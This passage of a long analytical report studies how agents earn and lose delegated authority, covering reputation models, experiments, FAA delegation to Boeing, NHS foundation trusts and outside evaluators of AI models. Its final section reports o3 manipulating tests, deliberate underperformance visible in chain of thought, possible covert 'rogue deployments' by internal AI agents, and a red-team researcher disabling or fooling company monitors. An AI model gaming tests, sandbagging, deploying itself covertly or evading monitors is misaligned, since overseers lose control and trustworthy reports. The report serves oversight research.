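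*Endogenous Vindication* (Lukyanov and Vlasova, 2025), a revised version, makes the mechanism precise. An expert decides whether to certify a project, which can't go ahead without the certificate. A good expert's assessments are right more often than a poor one's. A certified project succeeds only if its prospects were good and the client's effort pays off.

Suppose the expert's assessments are right 90% of the time if he is good and 60% if he is poor, and the public thinks both equally likely. A success raises the public's confidence that he is good from 50% to 60%, however hard the client worked. A failure lowers it to 46% if the client's effort had a 40% chance of paying off, but to 35% if it had an 80% chance.

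This can make an expert refuse to certify projects that would benefit his clients. Lukyanov and Vlasova show that if effort becomes less burdensome for clients, they work harder and each project becomes more valuable, yet the expert may withhold every certificate from then on. This can happen only if he cares a great deal about his future income and strongly dislikes uncertainty about it. Lukyanov and Vlasova do not claim that this is common. While he withholds certificates, the public learns nothing about him, so his reputation does not change.

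A simpler model, Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025), in *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*, shows when respected experts become too cautious. The expert recommends a safe or a risky option, and only the risky one puts his reputation at stake. If a success would raise his standing by *G* and a failure would lower it by *L*, he recommends the risky option only if its chance of success is at least

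*L*/(*G* + *L*).

An expert with little reputation might gain as much from a success as he would lose from a failure, so he needs a 50% chance of success for the risk to be worthwhile. If a famous expert would lose four times as much as he would gain, he needs an 80% chance. Experts therefore become more cautious as their reputation grows if the harm from a failure grows enough relative to the benefit of a success. Lukyanov and Vlasova also give examples in which the opposite happens.

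For a safety body, releasing a model is riskier than delaying it. A respected committee may therefore delay too much, while one that its leaders suspect of obstruction may delay too little. Shahanaghi (2024) likewise finds that concern for reputation makes an agent invest too early in projects with a large potential downside and too late in those that look profitable from the start. Because reputation can distort timing in either direction, leaders can't correct for it by always adding or always subtracting a few days.

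### Getting better evidence

The simplest improvement is to record forecasts before each decision. A body that asks for a delay could predict that two more weeks of testing will reveal a serious flaw. The test results would then provide some evidence about its judgment even if the release is delayed. The body should also state what it expects to happen if the company ignores the warning. Otherwise, if the company fixes the problem, a good forecast may look wrong.

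Forecasts can still mislead if the body chooses the questions. *Intelligent AI Delegation (2026)* points out that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. If good and poor bodies are both right 95% of the time because the questions are easy, even a large number of forecasts won't distinguish them. Someone else should therefore choose the questions. Even then, a body that predicts routine flaws well may not be good at recognising a rare catastrophe.

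Near misses are more common than serious incidents, so counting them speeds up learning. If a near miss follows 10% of releases under a good body and 30% under a poor one, a good body needs about 26 releases on average to shift the odds by a factor of 20, compared with 121 releases if only serious incidents are counted. But somebody has to report the near misses. If leaders hold each report against the body, or against the staff who found the problem, they will receive fewer reports and may conclude that safety has improved.

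Outside reviewers can examine some cases in which the body blocked or delayed a release. They could test the original version of the model in a closed environment and judge whether the delay was necessary. METR, a nonprofit that publishes assessments of AI companies' models and safety claims, has some of the expertise for this. The company should choose the cases at random, because a body that chose its own would pick the ones that made it look good.

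Suppose 80% of a good body's delays are necessary, compared with 60% of a poor one's. If reviewers never made mistakes, they would have to examine about 33 delays to shift the odds that a body is good by a factor of 20, the same number as for forecasts. If they were wrong 10% of the time, they would need about 54. A body that delays one release in three would take more than 160 releases to produce 54 delays. For rare decisions, a review is therefore more useful for finding out what went wrong in a particular case than for rating the body.

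In Lukyanov and Vlasova's model, occasional public reports on an expert's routine work eventually reveal how able he is, even if he has stopped taking the risk of certifying projects. But if such a report appears in only 5% of periods, he will wait at least 20 periods on average before he certifies another.

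## Experiments, surveys and company data on earned authority

A manager who has always delivered what he promised may get more freedom because of his record, because his division is growing, or because the chief executive likes him. It is therefore easier to show that good records come before wider authority than to show that they cause it. Most of the data concern a separate question, which is whether managers make better or worse decisions once they have more freedom.

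### Laboratory experiments

No known experiment tests the prediction of Li, Matouschek and Powell that an agent's power rises and falls for a while and then becomes permanent. One obstacle is that the games would often end too soon. Experimenters usually imitate a discount factor by giving the game a chance of ending after each round. At a discount factor of 0.9, only about 35% of pairs would get past the tenth round, and the earlier example usually takes longer than that to reach a permanent regime.

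The rest of the design would be fairly easy. A computer would decide at random whether the principal's preferred project was available, so honest agents would differ only in their luck. If agents who were lucky early on still had more power 15 rounds later, the result would fit the model. It would not be conclusive, because principals unsure of their agent's honesty would also react to his luck.

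The closest experiment, *Gradualism in a principal-agent interaction* (Baghirov, 2021), is much shorter. In each of three periods, a principal decides whether to hire an agent, who would see the facts and choose an action. A good agent wants the action that fits the facts, while a bad one always wants the same action. After each period, the principal learns the facts and what the agent did. Bad agents are so common that she would not hire anyone if there were only one period.

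In one version of the game, the stakes were the same in all three periods. In the other three versions, they started small and grew at different speeds. Agents had stronger incentives to protect their reputation when the stakes started smaller, and principals earned more when the stakes started small than when they were equal across periods.

Suppose that 100 points are at stake over three periods, and that a bad agent who takes his favourite action gains that period's points and loses the job. If the periods are worth 60, 30 and 10 points, he takes it immediately. If they are worth 10, 30 and 60, he would rather wait. But if every bad agent waited until the last period, a good record would not distinguish good agents from bad ones, and the principal would not hire anyone for that period. Some bad agents must therefore reveal themselves earlier, when they can do less damage.

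The experiment supports the idea that agents behave better when they expect further work. It is weaker evidence that principals reward good conduct with wider authority, because Baghirov set the stakes and the principals could only choose whether to hire. A company that wanted to copy the successful versions would let a new safety body decide minor releases first. The company would still have to worry about the last and largest release, when a bad agent would no longer need to protect its reputation.

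Bartling, Fehr and Schmidt (2012), in *Screening, Competition, and Job Design*, come closer to showing that records cause authority. Employers in their laboratory labour market chose how much freedom to give workers over their own effort. Two kinds of job emerged, one with little freedom and low wages, and the other with a lot of freedom, high wages and a larger share of the gains for the worker. In an earlier version of the article, Bartling and colleagues report that low-freedom jobs prevailed when employers could not screen workers, but that high-freedom jobs became much more common when they could, and more common still with competition.

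The experimenters decided whether employers could screen workers, so the screening caused the change. The result shows that principals delegate more when they can choose whom to trust. But the experimenters did not vary one worker's conduct and measure whether his freedom grew or shrank in response.

It may also depend on pay. *Discretion, Productivity, and Work Satisfaction* (2013), by the same economists, lists four conditions under which employers should grant discretion: discretion must raise productivity, employers must be able to screen workers by past performance, some workers must respond to high wages with high effort, and employers must pay such wages. A follow-up experiment showed that the gain in productivity is necessary. The two conditions about wages fit a safety committee poorly, because nobody pays its members for good decisions.

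Earlier results can affect later terms even when, unlike in screening, the employer has nothing to learn about the worker. *Repeated moral hazard and contracts with memory* reports a two-period experiment in which the tasks were technologically unrelated, but principals could still gain by offering a long-term contract that made the second period's terms depend on the first. Promised value follows the same logic, but the experiment used formal contracts, so it doesn't show whether principals would keep an informal promise of authority.

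### What executives say they reward

*Capital allocation and delegation of decision-making authority within firms* (Graham, Harvey and Puri, 2015) reports a February 2006 survey of about 10,700 chief executives, which received 1,180 replies from the United States. When asked what mattered in dividing capital among divisions, 71.3% of the American chief executives rated the manager's reputation for delivering on earlier projects as important or very important, as did 66.0% of American chief financial officers in a parallel survey. Among the chief executives, only the project's estimated net present value ranked higher, at 78.6%.

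Only 51.2% of the chief executives gave the same weight to the division's past returns. They apparently trusted the person more than the unit. Leaders who judge a safety committee this way would credit much of its record to the chair, so a new chair would have to earn their trust from the beginning.

Graham and colleagues extrapolate from capital to authority because decision rights often come with funding, but the two are not the same. When they measured delegation directly, they related it mainly to characteristics of the chief executive and the firm. Chief executives delegated more in large and complex firms, and less if they had been in the job a long time or if more of their pay depended on results. Those who had recently made several acquisitions were more likely to leave investment decisions to others. This fits Aghion and Tirole's argument that an overloaded boss gives up real authority,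 so an agent's freedom can change a great deal for reasons unrelated to his conduct.

The survey supports the claim that good records precede wider authority, but it relies on executives' own accounts of how they decide. Only 11% of the chief executives replied, most respondents ran private firms, and a single survey cannot show what happened to a manager after he failed. Graham and colleagues also cite an older analysis of decisions at 12 firms, which found that headquarters more often approved projects from managers who had delivered the returns they promised. This is evidence of what firms did, but the sample is very small.

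### Rose growers and their buyers

Trade records show more of what people do. Kenyan rose growers sell to foreign wholesalers on terms that no court can enforce, because neither side can prove what condition the roses were in when they arrived. A grower can break the agreement by selling the roses at the Dutch auctions instead, or a buyer by refusing to pay. *The Value of Relationships* (Macchiavello and Morjaria, 2015) uses four years of customs records to work out how much the two sides valued keeping their word.

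*The value of international business relationships*, published by Microeconomic Insights, explains the method, which assumes that a relationship must be worth at least as much as the largest temptation it survives. The grower could gain the difference between the auction price and the agreed price by breaking the agreement, and the buyer could gain the agreed price. Together, these gains equal the auction value of the roses. For many relationships, the temptation is greatest in the week of Valentine's Day. In the average relationship, the largest temptation in a season equaled almost four weeks' revenue.

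The theory of relational contracts implies that the parties should trade only as much as the relationship can protect. This matches the records, in which the quantity traded was about 9% lower when auction prices at the time of greatest temptation were 10% higher, so the total temptation hardly changed.

Trust also grew with experience. Macchiavello and Morjaria tracked each relationship across seasons and found that its value rose by about half when the number of past shipments doubled. This supports the claim that greater trust follows a good record, but it does not by itself show that the record caused the trust, because the two sides may also have become better at working together.

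Ethnic violence after Kenya's disputed election provided a stronger test in early 2008, when it kept about half the workers away from flower farms in the affected regions. Growers there cut their sales to the auctions by about 50% but their deliveries to regular buyers by only about 16%, even though auction prices were higher than most regular buyers paid.

The growers protected deliveries most in relationships with around 500 past shipments and less in both newer and older ones. Macchiavello and Morjaria argue that a new relationship was not yet worth much, while an old buyer already trusted the grower and would forgive a failure. A long record can therefore weaken the incentive to behave well, as in the reputation models where firms never change type.

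The study's closest evidence that conduct changes later treatment comes from the season after the violence. In the regions with violence, 16 of 94 relationships did not survive into that season, compared with 8 of 95 elsewhere. Growers who had delivered more reliably during the violence were more likely to keep their buyers, and they did better with them in the next season, though less so in older relationships. However, a well-run farm would probably have both delivered more during the violence and been a better partner afterwards.

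The reward was also more trade, rather than more say in decisions. Because buyers and growers pay each other, the model of Li and colleagues does not predict that their relationships will eventually settle into permanent regimes, so the rose data cannot test that part of the model.

### What people do with discretion

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied managers who already had discretion. Fifteen firms that hired for low-skilled service jobs introduced a test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whom they liked. If managers knew things about the applicants that the test missed, those who overrode it more often should have made better hires.

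Managers who overrode the hiring test more often made worse hires. Among 445 managers, those who overrode it one standard deviation more often than average hired workers whose time in the job was 6% to 7% shorter. The typical worker stayed 99 days, so the difference was about a week. Hoffman and colleagues found no evidence that these workers made up for leaving early by working faster.

Managers did not override the test at random. The data also leave out job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned him down would look as if he had ignored the test. Hoffman and colleagues reduced these problems by comparing managers at the same location with similar applicants. They also looked at applicants whom a manager passed over and then hired in a later month. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows stayed about 12% longer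 than the reds. Passed-over greens also stayed longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, but that estimate was imprecise.

Comparisons like this one are seldom possible with delayed AI models. The hiring study also doesn't show whether managers with bad records lose their discretion. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that firms might restrict the managers who override the test most, but they did not follow any firm that tried this.

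A field experiment in Punjab, Pakistan, had a more favourable result. Bandiera, Best, Khan and Prat (2021) gave more autonomy to randomly chosen government procurement officers. *The Impacts of Managerial Autonomy on Firm Outcomes* (Kala, 2024) reports that these officers then paid lower prices without buying worse goods. Because of this random assignment, the experiment is good evidence of the effects of autonomy, but it doesn't show how people earn it.

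The two results are compatible, because the value of discretion depends on what it replaces. The hiring managers were overriding a test that predicted who would stay, while the procurement officers were freed from checks before each purchase. VoxDev's *Autonomy* says such checks probably do more harm than good in many places. If even officers chosen at random do better without them, making officers earn their freedom first delays that improvement. *Autonomy* also warns that greater freedom might attract dishonest officers, and suggests rigorous audits after the purchase.

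### State firms that earned autonomy

In 1997 the Indian government began to let state-owned firms with a good financial record apply for autonomy. They needed a positive net worth and a profit in each of the previous three years. Before then, a ministry committee had to approve their large decisions. The boards of successful applicants only had to notify the government before investing, setting up joint ventures or introducing training and retirement schemes.

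There were three levels of autonomy. The second also required a pre-tax profit of at least 300 million rupees in one of the three years. The third had the strictest conditions, which eventually included several years at a lower level. The first two levels capped spending on each project, while the nine firms at the top level had no cap, according to Kala's *Supplement to "The Impacts of Managerial Autonomy on Firm Outcomes"* (2024).

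Here a good record did cause wider authority, because the rules tied authority to a firm's record. Ministries still had some choice, though, and firms had to apply. If ministries favoured the firms with the most to gain from autonomy, a simple comparison would exaggerate its benefits. Gunasekar and Sarkar (2019), in *Does Autonomy Matter in State Owned Enterprises?*, found that autonomy was associated with higher profitability and efficiency in Indian state firms, but this could partly reflect such selection.

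Kala avoided the problem by comparing firms that met the basic conditions before the programme existed with firms that did not, regardless of what happened to their applications. Her data cover all central government-owned firms over 18 years. After 1996, the eligible firms' value added rose relative to that of the others. They spent more on capital and labour, but their productivity did not change. The effects lasted for up to 12 years.

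The firms given autonomy also raised their prices further above their costs and invested less in employee housing, which the government valued and the managers did not. Whether their decisions improved therefore depends on whose aims count. Autonomy had larger effects in firms where the two sides had disagreed more, judging by the firms' past dividend payments. This need not mean that the government gained more from delegating to those firms, because managers who disagree with it more have more decisions to change once they are free.

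The managers may have gained personally too. An earlier version of *The Impacts of Managerial Autonomy on Firm Outcomes* reports that managers at firms with autonomy were more likely to join the board of a private company later. Such prospects give managers a reason to want autonomy for its own sake, as the models without payments assume.

As one safeguard, firms were supposed to appoint at least three independent directors before they used their autonomy. In 2003, six years into the programme, only 11% of the state firms that reported data had even one.

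Autonomy was much harder to lose than to gain. A firm that had earned it could keep it even if profits stopped. No firm in Kala's data gave up its autonomy, and the government revoked it only once. This lasting autonomy looks like one of the permanent regimes in the model of Li and colleagues, but it came from a published rule, not from promises that built up gradually. It also removed one reason to keep performing, since a firm's later record no longer affected its powers at that level.

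## Aviation and hospitals: authority granted and withdrawn by record

Indian state firms earned their autonomy under a published rule and almost never lost it. The US aviation regulator and the English health service also tried to match authority to performance, but both later withdrew some of the authority they had granted.

### A delegate with two masters

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of every new American airliner and then certify each finished plane, but it delegates part of this work to the manufacturers' employees. Congress first allowed such delegation in the 1920s, according to the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, a report by an expert panel that Congress required after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

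Under an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), a group of Boeing employees makes findings and issues certificates on the FAA's behalf. Although Boeing pays them, the law treats them as distinct from the company and requires them to act independently of it while they do this work.

In the models, the agent answers to one principal, but the members of Boeing's ODA unit in effect answer to both the FAA and Boeing. The FAA has less to offer them. It can widen or narrow the unit's authority, but Boeing decides who gets a raise and who keeps a job during layoffs.

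Boeing also tends to favor production, because it earns money by delivering planes, whereas a cautious safety body tends to favor delay. Boeing's record should be easier to judge than a safety committee's, because a crash can reveal a wrong approval, while a needless delay usually goes unnoticed. Boeing's closest counterpart in AI is a developer whose regulator lets it assess its own models.

### How the delegation widened

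In 2005 the FAA introduced Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which authorised whole organisations. It replaced a system that relied heavily on individually appointed engineers. A company could apply if it had demonstrated competence, integrity and expertise in certification. Boeing received its ODA in 2009.

On paper, Boeing had to earn its authority. But a change in FAA policy allowed the 2005 rule to open the same route to the whole industry, regardless of what Boeing had done.

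A better test came a few years later, when Boeing's record got worse. By 2015 the FAA had 13 open enforcement investigations against the company, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Most were about known problems that Boeing had failed to correct or had reported late. The investigators also found that employees who were supposed to represent the FAA were representing Boeing instead, which the terms of the delegation forbid.

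The FAA settled all 13 cases, and Boeing kept its delegated authority. Boeing paid $12 million, faced up to $24 million more if it broke the agreement, and promised that the two most senior people in its ODA unit would not advocate for the company. The committee's staff point out that the initial payment was about 0.015% of the more than $80 billion in gross profit Boeing made over roughly the same years. They also cite a June 2019 Washington Post report that Boeing had missed some of its obligations and that the FAA had not imposed the further penalties.

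If authority had followed the record, it would have shrunk in 2015. A principal who threatens to narrow an agent's freedom and then settles for a small fine makes her next threat less believable.

### What the inquiries found

The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, new flight-control software had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor.

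The House committee's staff concluded that the FAA had weakened its own oversight by delegating too much to Boeing. In several cases, Boeing employees with authority delegated by the FAA knew of safety concerns about the plane and raised them inside the company, but did not tell the FAA because no rule required it. Delegation thus left the FAA, as the principal, knowing less, because it no longer made the decisions that would once have brought it this information.

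In an internal Boeing survey in November 2016, 39% of these employees said they had experienced "undue pressure". Some of the problems were within the FAA, where senior managers had overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour, for instance over the protection of a rudder cable on the 737 MAX. In a later survey of the FAA's certification staff, 54% said the agency did not delegate appropriately.

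Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, and they examined only Boeing among the manufacturers with an ODA. The two surveys are harder to dismiss because one came from Boeing and the other from an FAA contractor.

Boeing reorganised its ODA unit in 2021 to separate its management from the design engineers and the business units. The expert panel for the FAA review, which conducted more than 250 interviews and reported in February 2024, found that this had reduced opportunities to interfere with the unit's members. But managers could still retaliate through pay and the rankings that decide who is furloughed first. Some employees told the panel they had missed an expected raise after bringing up a safety concern, according to ArcaMax's *Boeing workers still scared to raise safety concerns, say FAA-appointed experts*. The panel also found that both Boeing and the FAA had overruled findings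 by delegated staff.

The FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone. A month later, the Transportation Department's inspector general concluded in *FAA’s Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) that the FAA's own methods for finding and fixing production problems were ineffective.

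### Taking back the last signature

An airworthiness certificate confirms that an individual plane is safe to operate, and it is the last step before delivery. The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing these certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. Boeing kept the rest of its Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). The FAA renewed the ODA for three years in 2022, although Boeing had asked for five, and for another three in May 2025.

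The 2022 withdrawal matched Boeing's record well, because the FAA took back the final check on production of the 787 after Boeing had production problems with it. The match was looser in 2019, when the FAA took back the inspection of finished 737 MAX planes after crashes caused by a faulty design, which a factory inspection would not have caught. The FAA still had a practical reason to inspect each plane itself, since every one needed modifications before it could fly again.

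The FAA has also kept more of the design work for itself. When it approved the 737 MAX-7 in August 2026, after almost a decade of review, it said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls and other safety-critical areas (FAA, 2026).

In January 2024, a panel flew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in midair. Boeing's mechanics had removed it for repairs in the factory and had not secured it properly afterwards. Boeing had delivered the plane the previous October, when the FAA was issuing the certificate for every new 737 MAX, so the agency had approved this one itself. Taking that authority away from Boeing, a biased delegate, did not help here because the fault was behind a finished wall, where either side was unlikely to see it.

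The FAA had already taken back Boeing's power to certify its own jets as airworthy, so it punished the company by limiting production of the 737 MAX to 38 planes a month. It has since raised the limit in steps to 47, according to *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026).

### Alternating weeks

From 29 September 2025, Boeing could again issue the certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 planes on a trial basis, alternating weeks with the FAA (FAA, 2025). In July 2026, the agency reported that eight months of data showed comparable findings whichever side had issued the certificates (FAA, 2026). Boeing regained the authority to issue them for all planes of both types on 20 July.

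Authority seldom depends on such a direct comparison. The FAA could compare two judges who assessed similar planes from the same production lines over the same months, so a large difference in their findings would probably have come from the judges rather than the planes.

The trial has weaknesses, though. Boeing knew that the FAA was watching and had a strong reason to be strict until the trial ended. The agency gave no figures when it announced the result. Comparable findings can also mean that both sides overlook the same faults, and a few months of production can show little about rare and dangerous ones. A stricter design would have had both sides inspect the same planes without seeing each other's findings.

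The FAA had another reason to hand the work back, unrelated to Boeing's merits. It wanted its inspectors to work earlier in the production process, where they could still find a loose panel. The agency was overloaded, like the boss in Aghion and Tirole's model, and it may well have been right to give up the final check, which was a poor use of its attention.

The record still included pressure on delegated staff. About two weeks before it announced the trial, the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations in 2023 and early 2024. The agency said one Boeing employee had pressed a member of the ODA unit to approve a 737 MAX that the member considered non-compliant, so that the company could keep to its delivery schedule. *Boeing's $3.1 Million FAA Fine Payment Went Undisclosed* (Ryan, 2026) reported that Boeing has since paid. The FAA could reasonably argue that newer evidence mattered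 more, but the trial measured the quality of the planes, which can be good in months when nobody has to choose between meeting a deadline and addressing a defect.

As of December 2026, Boeing again certifies its own 737 MAX and 787 planes, and its ODA runs until mid-2028. Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026) describes the FAA's trust as crucial to Boeing's plans to build more planes, so the authority is a reward Boeing would not want to lose. Boeing cannot yet use all the freedom it has, since in November it was still struggling to raise 737 MAX output from 42 a month to the permitted 47, according to Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026). The inspector general's audit covers the FAA's oversight of manufacturers and their suppliers, and its results could change the terms again.

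### Stars for English hospitals

In 2000 the British government promised "earned autonomy" to hospitals in England's National Health Service (NHS). It would interfere less with better-performing NHS trusts, the public bodies that each run one or more hospitals or other services. From 2001 to 2005, each trust received an annual rating of zero to three stars. Waiting times counted most, but the ratings also covered finances, cleanliness and other measures.

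At first, only trusts with three stars could apply to become foundation trusts. A foundation trust could keep its surpluses, borrow within limits and make its own plans without taking orders from the health secretary. A new regulator, Monitor, authorised the first ten in April 2004.

Because hospitals gained or lost authority based on a public record, they had a reason to make that record look good. Bristol Eye Hospital met its target for new patients partly by delaying follow-up appointments, and its clinical director told a parliamentary committee that some patients had lost vision while they waited.

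The three-star condition did not last. Ministers wanted every trust to be able to apply by 2008, and the government elected in 2010 wanted all of them to become foundation trusts within about three years. After the star ratings ended, a trust needed the health secretary's support and had to convince Monitor that it was legally constituted, well governed and financially viable. Once ministers promise that every trust will qualify, they need the weak ones to pass too, and a trust without the status looks like a failure instead of an average performer. About 150 trusts eventually became foundation trusts, and the government abandoned the deadline for the rest.

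### Did autonomy help?

Foundation trusts often performed better than other trusts, but this is weak evidence that autonomy helped them, because the government had selected good performers. *Autonomy and performance in the public sector* (Verzulli, Jacobs and Goddard, 2018) therefore compared how each group's results changed over time. If autonomy helped, the foundation trusts' lead should have grown after they gained it. The study found little evidence of this in most of its measures of financial management, quality of care and staff satisfaction.

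Kala found that eligible Indian state firms, by contrast, grew after their government offered them autonomy. One reason may be that English hospitals gained less real freedom. They still had to meet national waiting-time targets and got most of their income from the same public budget. A hospital also can't expand into new markets as easily as a manufacturer can. The English policy seems to have been better at identifying good hospitals than at improving them, though some of its choices were badly wrong.

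### Mid Staffordshire

The rating of the trust that ran Stafford Hospital fell from three stars to none in 2004. The trust then sought to become a foundation trust. In 2006 it planned to save £10 million to balance its budget, partly by cutting about 150 posts. Statistics published in April 2007 put its death rate 27% above the rate expected for its mix of patients. The trust's managers blamed errors in how staff had coded patients' conditions, and the regional health authority largely accepted this explanation.

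Monitor made Mid Staffordshire a foundation trust on 1 February 2008. In March the Healthcare Commission, which regulated the quality of care, opened an investigation into deaths at the trust. The commission found appalling emergency care, and later inquiries heard that staff had left patients unwashed or without water within reach.

Robert Francis, the lawyer who led the public inquiry, reported in 2013 that the trust had put waiting-time targets, a balanced budget and foundation status ahead of acceptable care. Monitor had looked mainly at finances and governance, while another regulator was responsible for quality, and the two had not shared information well enough.

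The Mid Staffordshire trust therefore qualified for autonomy on a record that left out much of what mattered. Its wish for autonomy also contributed to the harm, because it improved the figures it was judged on by cutting the staff who looked after patients. The case shows a danger in rewarding an agent with future freedom when the principal can observe only part of his work. A stronger reward makes him shift effort from the work she can't see to the work she can.

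The star ratings had exposed the trust's problems in 2004, and there was a warning in the death rates before Monitor decided, but the authorities explained the evidence away. This one disaster therefore does not prove that the ratings were worthless. The government eventually put the trust into administration and dissolved it in 2014.

### Freedoms that faded and came back

Other foundation trusts lost much of their freedom even though they had not failed. As money became scarce in the 2010s, national NHS bodies gave every trust an annual financial target. Foundation trusts could formally refuse theirs, but they lost access to extra funding if they did. A 2022 law allowed NHS England, the body that runs the service nationally, to limit an individual foundation trust's capital spending.

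Baker, Gibbons and Murphy's phrase "loaned, not owned" only partly applies to foundation trusts. They owned their status, because Parliament had written it into law, but the government, as principal, controlled their money and later changed the law. A formal right protects discretion against managers who change their minds, but much less against a government with the majority to change the law.

In 2025 the government revived the idea. Its ten-year plan for the health service promised more freedom to the best performers and again set a date for everyone else, aiming to make every NHS provider a foundation trust by 2035. On 2 December 2026, Pownall reported in the Oldham Evening Chronicle that The Christie, a cancer hospital in Manchester, had gained "advanced" foundation trust status, which will give it more flexibility over its planning, decisions and finances (*The Christie granted advanced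 foundation trust status*). The Christie had been a foundation trust since 2007, so the fact that it had to earn more flexibility again suggests that little of the original promise was left.

The new freedoms may not be stable either, because the body that oversees them may disappear soon after a trust has earned them. *Health Bill threatens to derail Burnham's drive for public control* (Collis, 2026) describes how a Health Bill that would abolish NHS England was back before the House of Lords in October 2026. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Health Bill* (2026) sets out changes for trusts and foundation trusts.

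### Why authority moved

| Step | Authority | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing receives its ODA, 2009 | Wider | Change of policy, with qualifications to meet |
| Boeing's settlement, 2015 | Almost unchanged | A bargain, despite a bad record |
| FAA takes back 737 MAX certificates, 2019 | Narrower | Disaster |
| FAA takes back 787 certificates, 2022 | Narrower | Record |
| FAA returns both, 2025 to 2026 | Wider, in two steps | Record, and a better use for inspectors |
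| First foundation trusts, 2004 | Wider | Record |
| Drive to include all trusts, to 2014 | Wider | Timetable |
| Mid Staffordshire's authorisation, 2008 | Wider | An incomplete record, under a timetable |
| Central spending controls, 2016 to 2022 | Narrower for all | Money and politics |
| Advanced status, 2025 to 2026 | Wider for some | Politics, then record |

The reasons in the last column are judgments, and several steps had more than one reason. Even so, the record alone was seldom enough to grant or withdraw authority. In both aviation and hospitals, someone first had to create a scheme under which the record counted, and disasters or budgets could override it.

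Boeing lost authority abruptly and regained it slowly. Nearly seven years passed before it could again certify every 737 MAX, and the last ten months of that were a gradual return that began with certifying planes in alternate weeks. None of the models predicts quite this pattern. Rantakari's comes closest because it always allows authority to recover, but in that model authority moves in small steps in both directions. A principal can learn much more about her delegate from a crash than from a month of good planes, so she would naturally cut his authority faster than she restores it.

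Neither case reached a permanent regime as Li and colleagues define it. The FAA has no other large American airliner maker to turn to, and the government can't do without its hospitals, so neither can credibly threaten permanent exclusion. They can't credibly promise permanent freedom either, because the next administration or Parliament can change the terms.

Both cases are well documented because people died. Delegates who used their authority well for decades did not attract an 18-month investigation, so the two cases can't show how often earned authority fails. They also can't show that a stricter principal would have prevented the deaths, because investigators who start from a disaster will find warning signs, and some of the same signs may exist at companies that never had a disaster. To interpret the 39% of Boeing's delegated employees who reported undue pressure, we would need the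 same survey from other manufacturers with an ODA, and the House committee did not examine those manufacturers.

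## Outside evaluators' access over successive AI model releases

Outside evaluators who test AI models have no power like the FAA's to refuse to certify a finished plane. The AI company decides what they see, how long they have and what they can publish. Their discretion has grown a great deal since 2023, and much of that growth came in the autumn of 2026, after a security incident and a round of public pledges.

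### Tests before a launch

Starting with GPT-4, OpenAI let outside organisations test checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model still in development, before launch, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Apollo Research, which looks for signs that AI models deceive the people who build them, reported after its first year that it had also tested OpenAI's service for customising models before it opened (Apollo Research, 2024). But evaluators often got only the final checkpoint shortly before a launch, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026).

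Early access to a model did not guarantee enough time to test it. OpenAI launched its reasoning model o3 in April 2025. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, OpenAI said that assessors had received both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR, one of those assessors, complained of having relatively little time with o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, and thought more effort would have drawn better performance out of them. METR still noticed that o3 tended to manipulate tests in its own favour. OpenAI denied that it was compromising safety.

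A short test can reveal a fault but gives little reason to believe there are no others. METR's results on o3 would therefore have been weak evidence that the model was safe, however good METR's judgment was.

Later in 2025, OpenAI tried a different arrangement for gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download and retrain. It wanted to know whether a malicious user could retrain them to be dangerous, for instance in biology. Few outsiders have the equipment to test this, so OpenAI did the retraining itself and asked outside assessors to criticise its methods. Over several weeks, the assessors saw the results and recommended changes. OpenAI adopted some recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting the others.

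By Aghion and Tirole's measure, the assessors therefore had some real authority over how OpenAI tested the models. OpenAI had not asked them to decide whether to release the models.

For GPT-5, OpenAI gave some assessors versions of the model without the usual safety measures, along with selected results from its own tests. Several could also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. That reasoning can show that a model is deliberately doing badly on a test, which may not be clear from its answers alone.

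The assessors' freedom to publish changed less. In November 2025, OpenAI released extracts from its contracts with them. The contracts required assessors to get written approval before publishing anything, and treated everything a model produced before its launch as confidential. OpenAI said it reviewed their drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It offered to pay all assessors regardless of their results, and some declined.

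### Reviews of a company's own case

METR's access at Anthropic grew through reviews of the company's written arguments about risk. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared unredacted drafts of its case that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting on their own. In March 2026, METR (2026) also reviewed the unredacted version of the equivalent case for Claude Opus 4.6. A reviewer who has read the unredacted text can tell the public whether the redacted passages support the published ones.

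METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, assessed four companies at once. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought, and information on how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, the company approved what non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. METR designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals, whether or not a launch was near.

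METR concluded that AI agents working inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", running without anyone's knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. For the same project, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic posing as a misbehaving AI model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming.

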